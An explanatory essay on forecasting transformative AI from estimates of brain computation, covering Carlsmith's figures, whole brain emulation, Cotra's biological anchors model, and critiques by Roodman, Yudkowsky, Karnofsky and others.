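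Learning inside cells could also take more computation than Carlsmith allows. His estimate assumes that learning mostly adjusts synapses, but the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may also tune its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane. Neurons have many more ion channels than synapses. Biologists know little about the molecular machinery involved, so they cannot rule out that it adds a lot of computation. Carlsmith replies that this ignorance is not itself a reason to expect that it does.

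Other evidence points to lower figures. The activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can often be described with about ten variables, perhaps because neurons are unreliable and the brain uses many of them to represent one quantity. A digital computer would not need that redundancy. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones, though he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

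### Emulating a whole brain

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain's workings into software, and the computing power it needs depends on how much detail the copy must preserve. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated that it would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to model groups of neurons and 10⁴³ FLOP/s to model the random behaviour of single molecules. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces their estimates for three levels of detail in between, with the earliest year in which they expected $1 million to buy enough computing power for each.

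| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Earliest year, from the trend in commodity computers | Earliest year, from the trend in supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemistry within cells (the metabolome) | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

Participants at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation informally agreed that the level of detail needed lay somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. The compute estimates for those two levels differ by seven orders of magnitude. Carlsmith notes that the table's figure for the spiking network looks inconsistent with the method used for its other figures.

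The supercomputer forecast for 2019 was too early. A V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020, so $1 million bought 100 of them, which together provided 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If computing per dollar keeps growing 1.5x a year, $1 million will buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s around 2031, roughly midway between the two forecasts.

A shortage of good experimental data now holds back brain emulation more than hardware does, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* describes test runs on large clusters of graphics chips that approached the scale of the human brain, using simplified biology. For mammalian brains, the main hardware limits are now memory and the speed of connections between chips, rather than computing power.

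The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how much is still unknown about simulating a brain. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020 nobody had a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and the 2025 models reproduce only specific behaviours. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". An AI that does the brain's tasks by other means could be built before then.

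### Comparing the brain with hardware, and the effect on dates

In 2020 a V100 delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's main range. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, delivered 4 × 10¹⁷, which is above it. If FLOP/s per dollar grows 1.5x a year, the 2020 price of a V100 should buy slightly more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, by the end of 2026. AI developers' clusters are far faster. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 100 days averages about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times the central figure and 100 times the top of the main range.

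These comparisons make the chips look more capable than they are because they leave out memory. If each synapse takes one byte to store, the brain holds 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes. A V100 holds about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes, so storing the synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 of them, even if ten could do the arithmetic.

If the computing requirement stays fixed and computing per dollar grows 1.5x a year, the crossing formula gives the date when hardware reaches each brain estimate. The table starts from the V100 GPU and the Fugaku supercomputer in 2020.

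| If matching the brain takes | A $10,000 computer is fast enough | A $1 billion computer is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | About 2014 | Before 2020 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | About 2026 | Before 2020 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | About 2037 | Before 2020 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | About 2060 | About 2039 |

Uncertainty about how much computation the brain does greatly affects the date when $10,000 will buy hardware that matches it. Across Carlsmith's main range, that date varies by 23 years, and including 10²¹ FLOP/s doubles the spread. Raising the budget to $1 billion brings each date forward by about 20 years. If growth in available compute and better methods together narrow the gap by a factor of 10 each year, the main range spans only 4 years.

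The best-funded developers passed the whole main range years ago, so where the true figure falls within it no longer affects when they will have enough hardware. Better neuroscience could change that only by showing that the brain's tasks take more than about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Otherwise, these developers already have enough computing power to run a system that matches the brain, but they have yet to produce one. Producing a system can take far more computation than running it. In an example Carlsmith gives, an image classifier needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

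## Using the brain to estimate training compute: the biological anchors report

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how fast a computer must be to run a mind, but their dates did not depend on how much computation it takes to produce one. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate that amount. The report is a draft of more than 200 pages that she wrote at Open Philanthropy and released for comment.

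Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many copies would together amount to transformative AI (TAI). She pictured TAI making the economy grow ten times faster than it does today. The report divides this question into how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods and when anyone could pay for it.

The brain shows that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence, but it is unclear which computation to count. One could count the computation a person's brain performs while growing up, or the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons evolved, which is about 10¹⁷ times as much. Cotra used six such estimates, called anchors, and gave each a probability.

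### The formula

Four of the six anchors start from the size of the model and then work out how much experience it needs:

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

- F is the computation the model does per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model a subjective second is however long it takes to process three or four words.
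- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. It measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.
- P is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. K × Pᵅ is the number of data points, each of them H subjective seconds long. Cotra's central values are about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α.

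Cotra centred F on 10¹⁶, ten times the central estimate for the brain that she took from Carlsmith's work, because she expected the neural networks of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than brains. Paul Christiano, who advised on the report, had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Cotra derived a model's parameter count, P, from F, the FLOP it performs per second. A typical network does 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. From human reaction times, speaking speeds and the firing rates of synapses, she estimated that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. Each parameter then uses 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP a second, so a model with an F of 10¹⁶ has between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on 3 × 10¹⁴, which is close to the number of synapses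 in the brain.

Suppose the horizon is one year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds. The formula then gives:

- Data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)⁰·⁸ ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴
- Compute per data point: 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ = 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- Total: about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP

Each data point would take about three times as much compute as the most compute-intensive training run of 2019, which produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft.

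Cotra gave each input a probability distribution rather than a single value, and her published medians are lower than the product of the central values. For long horizons her median is 10³⁸, half the figure above. For short horizons it is 10³¹, whereas the central values give 2 × 10³². This twentyfold discrepancy is small compared with the difference between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians, which is a factor of ten million.

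### How long the horizon is

Almost all of that difference comes from H, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Training compute is proportional to H, so a horizon of one year requires about 30 million times as much compute as a horizon of one second.

Short horizons are enough for much useful work. To automate customer service calls, a developer could train a language model on text from the internet, train it further on transcripts of calls, and then improve it with customers' ratings. A call lasts a few minutes, but the effective horizon is probably much shorter, because much of what the model must learn is how to write sensible English, and a word or two is enough to show whether it is improving at that. Cotra expected methods like this to automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of paid work.

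She doubted that this would be transformative. A model that took over most jobs, or did the hardest parts of science, would have to learn unfamiliar things about as efficiently as people do. Neural networks learned far less efficiently. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while a professional needs a few years of practice. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language.

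The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, makes the same kind of small adjustment after every batch of data. Researchers had used it for decades without making it much more data-efficient, so Cotra guessed that they would not design a replacement that learned as efficiently as people. She thought they would instead have to train a model that develops its own way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution did something similar by selecting animals that learned well, with feedback once a generation. Generations lasted months or years, so Cotra took that as the default horizon for meta-learning.

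If Cotra's theory was right, meta-learning should have been too expensive to demonstrate by 2020. She checked this with the example of a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which puts the model between a bee and a mouse. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million. The lack of a demonstration was not evidence for or against the theory, because no company had a reason to spend that much on one and meta-learning might have been missing for many other reasons.

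Cotra also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, much as parents praise a child for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and string them together. Some long-term skills may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes in a game that takes about 20 minutes, and it won largely because its quick tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

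Most real tasks need skills with different horizon lengths, and the average horizon depends on how well short-horizon skills transfer to long-horizon ones. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on up to a horizon of 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody knew what q was, and Cotra found that people's intuitions about questions like this explained much of their disagreement over timelines.

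*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests applying the formula separately to each phase of training. A language model first learns to predict text, which has a horizon of one word, and then learns from human feedback on its answers, which arguably has a longer horizon. A long horizon would then raise the compute estimate only for the phase that has it.

### The six anchors

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to about 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. She based a neural network anchor on each range and added three other anchors.

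| Anchor | Where the figure comes from | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, learning from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
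| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than all of these | | | 10% |

(Epoch AI's summary of the report gives the short and long horizons each other's weights.)

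The lifetime anchor is closest to the older forecasts. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Training AlphaStar had already used a tenth of that.

Cotra thought 10²⁴ was far too low and multiplied it by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. One reason was that artificial networks need much more experience than people. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also start with knowledge that evolution has built in, such as a sense of what faces look like, and a model would have to acquire this some other way. Finally, Cotra thought a lifetime of learning was more like the energy needed to manufacture something than the energy needed to run it. In Christiano's comparison, human products did worse on manufacturing, which took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much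 energy as nature uses.

This raised the median to 10²⁷ FLOP, and an economic argument raised it again to 10²⁸. AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million to train. If a slightly larger run could transform the economy, Cotra reasoned, some company would probably have done it by 2020, or at least be making a lot of money from something close to it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of anything between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution. But a company would only have paid for such a run if it had known the run would work, so the argument is weaker for runs that cost far more than anyone had yet risked.

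The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution had much less to search through than the brain's size suggests. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, which is tiny compared with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network with so few parameters that still did 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. Existing designs use each parameter a handful of times per step, and this one would have to do so millions of times. She took more seriously the idea that the genome indicates how much of a model's training has to involve long horizons. But if the genome were the right guide, a model that quickly learns new video games should have cost less than $3 million to train, and several attempts to produce one had failed.

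For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied three rough numbers:

- Nervous systems have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
- She assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time.
- She gave each of them 10⁴ FLOP/s, about right for a nematode, a tiny worm with some 7,500 synapses.

The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. The worm is a more reasonable choice than it sounds because nematodes are so numerous that together they do about 10²⁵ FLOP every second. That is slightly more than all human brains do, and large human populations have existed for only a tiny fraction of that history.

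Cotra set the weights by starting with the highest compute estimates. She thought it about 90% likely that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough, because AI had already come a long way on far less compute than evolution used. By her count, AlphaStar's entire training run took less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was plainly more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. She put 80% on the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less compute. She gave the medium horizon the largest single weight because she thought developers could probably shorten a horizon of months by a factor of 100 or 1,000, but were less likely to shorten it by a factor of a million.

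### When anyone can afford it

The second half of the report projects the price of computation, the budget for the largest training run and the falling amount of compute needed. In these projections, each changes at a steady rate until it approaches a limit.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off once it had fallen by a factor of a million.

Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to rise rapidly to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which itself would grow 3% a year. She based the limit on earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* objects that $1 billion by 2025 seemed too high, and that Cotra assumed developers would clearly see how much they stood to gain from building a transformative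 model, which might be the most favourable case rather than the typical one.

**Algorithms.** Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained successive image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could test each new idea directly on image classification but had no transformative model to test ideas on, and building one might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the report, quotes her warning that this adjustment left massive room for judgment.

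The halving time and the limit differ by anchor. The dates in the last column come from a rough calculation that starts from 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 and treats every limit as a sudden stop.

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Most it can fall by 2100 | Median becomes affordable around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100 times | 2029 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100 times | 2037 |
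| Genome | 3 years | 1,000 times | 2044 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000 times | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000 times | 2063 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000 times | 2100 |

On these assumptions, cheaper computation and bigger budgets increase available compute about 1.9x a year after 2025. Where the compute requirement also halves every two years, the gap between the two shrinks by a factor of about 2.6 each year. The budget reaches its limit in the early 2040s, and progress then slows sharply. This slowdown is why the long-horizon anchor is reached so much later than the medium-horizon one. Their median requirements differ by a factor of about 3,000, which would take only eight years to cover if progress continued at 2.6x a year.

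### The forecast

Cotra's model gives an 8% chance that a developer can afford to train a transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. If training takes more compute than the evolution anchor implies, the model assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century, so the probability cannot rise above 90%.

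These are forecasts of when the compute becomes affordable, and Cotra expected the probabilities for TAI itself to differ. She thought the model was likely to overstate the chance of an early arrival, because regulation or some other obstacle might delay TAI even after the compute was available. It was also likely to understate the chance of arrival by a late date, because researchers would probably find other routes that did not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

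Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive version. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the probability of TAI by 2036 is 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive one. The conservative median is 2090. The same model can thus give very different dates, depending on inputs that Cotra considered defensible.

By comparison, the unusual anchors make little difference. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that the highest and lowest largely cancel out. Removing every anchor except the medium horizon hardly changes the forecast. The review also quotes AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that the model is overconfident because it uses single values for quantities such as the halving time of prices. Cotra gave the compute requirement a range of more than a dozen orders of magnitude, but her main forecast has just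 one path for prices and one for spending, so it leaves out much of the uncertainty about how quickly developers will be able to afford the required compute.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, Holden Karnofsky called this the most informative forecast he knew of, but considered its many assumptions a weakness. He later defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on when transformative AI might arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for discarding the method altogether.

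### Disputes over the evolution anchor

Several critics argue that the estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP leaves out much of what evolution did, so it may be too low to serve as an upper limit. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects their objections and estimates how much each would change the figure.

Cotra counted only the computation inside nervous systems. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed the report, objected that rerunning evolution would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in and bodies to connect their brains to it. Nuño Sempere suggested two comparisons. A computer that can run the video game Minecraft does about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere ran on a machine capable of 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, these come to about 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, both negligible compared with 10⁴¹.

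But those figures cover only one simulated world, and the evolution anchor has 10²¹ animals alive at once. If each animal needed its own surroundings in as much detail as Minecraft's, the environment would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, and the brains' share would be negligible. The environment takes less compute than the brains only if it needs under 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal. Elsewhere in the report, Cotra expected environments to take much less compute than the models learning in them. That is plausible for a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, but much less plausible for a worm.

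Other critics tried to count all the computation involved. A blogger called Meanderingmoose proposed simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom, which would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP even at one FLOP per atom per second. Ege Erdil used Landauer's principle to calculate how much computation the energy Earth receives from the Sun could support. After large deductions for inefficiency and for energy that evolution did not use, he arrived at 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

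Ahuja and Schmidt thought Erdil's approach was better than Cotra's, but that he assumed far too much computation per joule. They replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human brain, or of the whole human body, because sunlight falling on the Earth surely produces less computation per joule than a person does. This gives upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's efficiency and 1.7 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the body's, both slightly below Cotra's figure.

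This is weaker support for Cotra than it seems. At Carlsmith's central figures, the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts. At that efficiency, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, would be enough for 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. The much lower limits must therefore also depend on other inputs, such as how little of the energy went into evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt warned that the conversion from energy to FLOP was strange and might be fundamentally flawed.

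Another objection is that we may have been lucky. Only a species that evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve, so the fact that it happened here is little evidence of how often it happens. If most planets like ours never produce intelligent life, rerunning evolution once would probably fail. Erdil estimated that allowing for this could raise the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, but he also gave a reason to make no adjustment. In the model he used, the very unlikely steps should be spread fairly evenly through evolutionary history, with the last about 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the past 10 million years, they were probably not among those steps.

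Some considerations would lower the figure. Natural populations are as large as their surroundings can feed, which may be far larger than an efficient search needs. An animal's survival also depends heavily on chance, while engineers can test directly for the abilities they want. Cotra deliberately did not adjust for these inefficiencies, hoping they would offset computation she had left out, including the evolution of the cells that came before neurons. Hobbhahn cut the anchor's weight to 3% because he thought evolution was such an inefficient method.

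Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between the compute evolution actually used and the compute engineers would need to get the same result by a similar method. The estimate of 10⁶⁰ may be a fair attempt at the first, but only the second matters to a forecast, because nobody would simulate every atom of every animal to build an AI.

The dispute also has little effect on Cotra's dates. The evolution anchor has a weight of 10%, and its median compute estimate becomes affordable only around 2100. If the true figure were so high that the anchor never became affordable, the 78% chance of TAI by 2100 would fall by about five percentage points and the median date would barely change.

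### Roodman's objection to averaging

The economist David Roodman reviewed an earlier draft in April 2020 and questioned Cotra's use of a weighted average to combine the anchors' probability distributions. He pointed out that all six anchors were supposed to measure the same thing, the compute needed to train a transformative model. Statisticians usually combine independent measurements of one quantity by multiplying their distributions and rescaling the result, so that the answer has to be reasonably consistent with all of them.

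The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose two anchors are bell curves centred on 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. Averaging them produces two humps, with half the probability around each centre. Multiplying them produces one narrow hump at 3 × 10³⁴, a value that is unlikely under both anchors.

Readers who defended Cotra replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses rather than measurements. Either a horizon of seconds is enough or it is not, so if the short-horizon anchor predicts 10³¹ and the long-horizon anchor predicts 10³⁸, one of them is wrong, and neither supports a figure in between. The defenders argued that the right procedure is therefore to weight each hypothesis by its probability, as Cotra did. They are right on this point, because Cotra defined each weight as the probability that the smallest sufficient amount of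 compute is roughly what that anchor predicts, and only one anchor can give the smallest amount.

Independently of his objection to averaging, Roodman suggested a single model with two levels of training. At the lower level, one network learns, as an animal does while it grows up. At the upper level, researchers try out different designs, as evolution did, and each trial requires a whole training run. The lifetime anchor then estimates the compute for one trial and the evolution anchor the compute for all of them, so they are no longer competing estimates of the same quantity. Cotra's spending forecast covers only the final training run, but in Roodman's model the total also depends on how many large trials researchers need before they find a design that works. Hanson had told Moravec 22 years earlier that Moravec's model left out this factor.

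## The objection that brain compute does not tell us when AGI arrives

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra all estimated when developers would have enough compute for AGI. Their dates predict when AGI will arrive only if developers also know by then how to use that compute to build it. Critics have said since the 1970s that this knowledge is harder to get than the hardware. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the risks of AI, argued that this makes brain-based dates close to worthless.

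### McCarthy and Allen on missing ideas

In the 1970s most AI researchers thought Moravec's hardware estimates were far too pessimistic. Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, who thought existing computers were good enough, joked that the field was short of two Newtons and three Einsteins. On that view, AGI depended on discoveries, and nobody could predict their timing from hardware trends.

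McCarthy may have been right that a 1970s mainframe could run a mind if its programmers knew enough, since nobody has shown that it couldn't. But he was wrong about where progress would come from, because programs for vision and chess improved mainly as they got more computing power.

In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves revived the objection against Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity", a transformation brought about by superhuman AI, by 2045. AI Impacts outlines their reasoning in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Science would have to accelerate massively to understand the brain by 2045, but Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake"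 instead. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) protested that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, because Allen cited only the 2001 essay and did not address the book's arguments. This was partly fair, since Kurzweil had proposed to get the software by scanning the brain. But the dispute then depends on how fast neuroscience will advance, and Allen and Greaves have been closer to the truth about that so far, since biologists still cannot reproduce the full behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons.

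Developers advanced AI anyway by building large neural networks from scratch and training them, without understanding the brain in detail or even how the finished networks worked. To some extent, they used compute in place of that knowledge.

### Yudkowsky's three factors

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, built his argument on this trade-off between compute and knowledge. The essay is an imaginary dialogue in which he debates Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He says that the date of AGI depends on:

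- how much computing power is available over time
- how much people know about cognition and algorithms over time
- how much computing power it takes to build AGI at each level of knowledge

Only computing power makes a steady chart. Nobody has a good measure of knowledge (Yudkowsky calls counting scientific papers silly), and people know almost nothing about how much compute AGI would take at any given level of it. His argument then runs like this:

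1. Someone can build AGI once available compute reaches the amount required.
2. The amount required falls as knowledge accumulates.
3. One line is rising and the other is falling, so they will cross. It is therefore safe to predict that AGI will arrive eventually.
4. Predicting when they cross takes both lines, and forecasters have only the rising one.
5. The brain cannot supply the falling line. It shows how much compute evolution's design uses, but people will build AGI by very different methods, and the brain does not reveal what those methods will need.

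He illustrates the problem with a joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could say when the world would be in danger without knowing today's minimum. Similarly, forecasters using the crossing formula know how fast available compute grows (g), but not how much compute AGI would require today (R0) or how fast that requirement falls (k).

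Suppose the richest developer can afford a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP today, and that this limit grows tenfold every five years. Suppose also that training AGI with today's methods would take 10³⁴ FLOP. The growth in affordable compute is the same in every row of this table.

| What happens to knowledge | AGI becomes affordable after |
|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything new | 50 years |
| The requirement falls tenfold every ten years | 33 years |
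| The requirement falls tenfold every five years | 25 years |
| It falls tenfold every ten years, and a breakthrough in year 10 cuts it by a further factor of 100,000 | 17 years |
| Today's methods turn out never to work, but a discovery in year 40 makes 10³⁰ FLOP enough | 40 years |

In the last row, the hardware is ready ten years before the idea, which is the situation McCarthy thought he was in. The other rows also depend on the starting figure of 10³⁴. If the requirement falls tenfold every ten years, the wait is 20 years when it starts at 10³⁰ and 47 years when it starts at 10³⁸.

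Cotra's model accounts for advances in knowledge by letting the computing requirement fall steadily. Yudkowsky replied that AGI's builders will take an approach that uses computing power differently, rather than carry out the one she describes with less of it.

Yudkowsky drew examples from AI's history. When Moravec wrote *Mind Children*, a chess program searched through possible moves and had no large training phase. In 2007 a winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the outputs of 107 separate models, because there was no standard way to get better answers from one model by giving it much more compute. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on huge amounts of data, soon provided a way. Training then took vastly more compute than running the trained model. Moravec's estimate of 10¹³ operations a second left out training, and Cotra included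 it. Yudkowsky argues that the next change of method could make her quantities irrelevant too, for example if the first AGI has an important component that isn't a neural network.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) thought this overstated how often AI research changes methods. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been a contender since the field began. Methods may have changed more often in the past because they were making little progress. He thought a dramatically new approach was possible but saw no basis for confidently expecting one to dominate by 2040.

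### The 20-watt comparison

Yudkowsky argues that matching the brain's computation is no more valid a way to date AGI than matching its power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will use 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power, which they could do before anyone wrote an AI program. He says we recognize this reasoning as absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Neurons use it to pump ions across their membranes, while chips use it to switch transistors. He argues that brains and AGIs will use computation just as differently, and that comparing them seems reasonable only because we don't yet know the details.

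Scott Alexander made up a similar case in *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the dispute. A Victorian scientist wants to predict when people will build spaceships. He uses the moon's size as his anchor because the moon travels through space. The longest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, and he puts the moon at 350,000 metres, about a tenth of its actual diameter. If ships double in length every 18 years, they will be as big as the moon in 2052. Alexander admits that he adjusted the numbers to match Cotra's median. The scientist is wrong to track size, because space travel depends on inventing rockets.

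Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if power behaved as computation does. AI would have to get systematically better as it used more power, not counting waste. It would have to have shown insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect, and begun to succeed at vision and speech as its power use approached the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure. He thought engineers were more likely to match the brain's use of computation, which is a matter of software, than its use of energy, which is a matter of hardware.

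This answers part of the argument. AI did improve as developers gave it more computation, whereas ships got no closer to space by growing longer. But that shows only that more compute helps, not that human-level ability appears at about the brain's level of compute. To show that, Karnofsky needs the comparisons between AI systems and animals, which are loose. Cotra had compared DeepMind's StarCraft player to a honeybee in both compute and impressiveness, and Alexander asked, "Impressive at what?" He was also uneasy about the comparisons between human inventions and nature that Cotra used to adjust her brain estimate, which span five orders of magnitude and change over time. Solar panels were several orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts a few decades ago and may be better a few decades from now.

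### Whether the brain wastes computation

Yudkowsky is certain that a mind as capable as a person's could run on fewer operations per second than the brain makes good use of. One reason is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and by neuroscientists' rule of thumb, anything the brain does at the speed of perception takes no more than 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast processor can do the work of 1,000 slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but the reverse generally isn't true, because many calculations need the result of the previous step. In Yudkowsky's example, running a spreadsheet at 100 steps a second might require a billion processors, even though spreadsheets don't inherently take that much computation.

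Neurons are also noisy, so adding two 16-bit numbers exactly would take more synapses than transistors. A precise machine can easily imitate a noisy one, though.

His remaining reason comes from thermodynamics. He estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows. ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the fuel that cells run on, may be close to 100% efficient, but evolution has had more than 1.5 billion years to improve it. General intelligence is much younger, and younger than neurons, so he finds it hard to believe that its software is even 1% efficient.

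One reader of the essay disputed the thermodynamic figure. Cells copy DNA for about one molecule of fuel per bit, which is within roughly a factor of ten of the usual physical limit, and that limit is too low for fast, reliable computation. Another reader replied that this was irrelevant because what matters is how many operations intelligence takes, not how much energy each one uses. That is correct, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's thermodynamic argument, since a brain could waste energy on every spike and still run an excellent algorithm. His arguments from speed and noise are better because they directly concern the number of operations.

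Together they make it likely that AGI could eventually run on less computation than a brain. They are little help in estimating how much the first AGI will need, because its design may be far from the best possible. Yudkowsky agrees that the first AGI could need more or less hardware than a brain. Karnofsky would not bet that an AGI built in the coming decades will be much more than 100 times as efficient as the brain.

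### Whether brain-based figures are predictably too high

Yudkowsky recalls that around 2006, someone on the internet estimated that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain and concluded that AGI was a long way off. He immediately dismissed the figure as far too high. Rerunning evolution appeals to people because it requires no knowledge of how to design a mind, so almost anything researchers learn should lead to a method that needs less compute. He didn't know then that the more efficient method would be gradient descent, the training method behind deep learning. He estimates that it has since reduced the compute required by ten orders of magnitude.

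He suggests that readers who insist on using biology place the compute requirement for AGI somewhere between what evolution used and what one brain uses. As knowledge grows, the requirement moves from the first towards the second. It has already moved a long way and will probably move further, so Cotra's estimate should also turn out too high. He calls this a clever argument for people who are going to make the mistake anyway, and doesn't rely on it himself.

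Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who commented on the essay, objected that Cotra's framework already did this. It does include both ends of the range and a compute requirement that falls over time. But another change as large as the one Yudkowsky describes would exceed every limit Cotra set on how far the requirement could fall.

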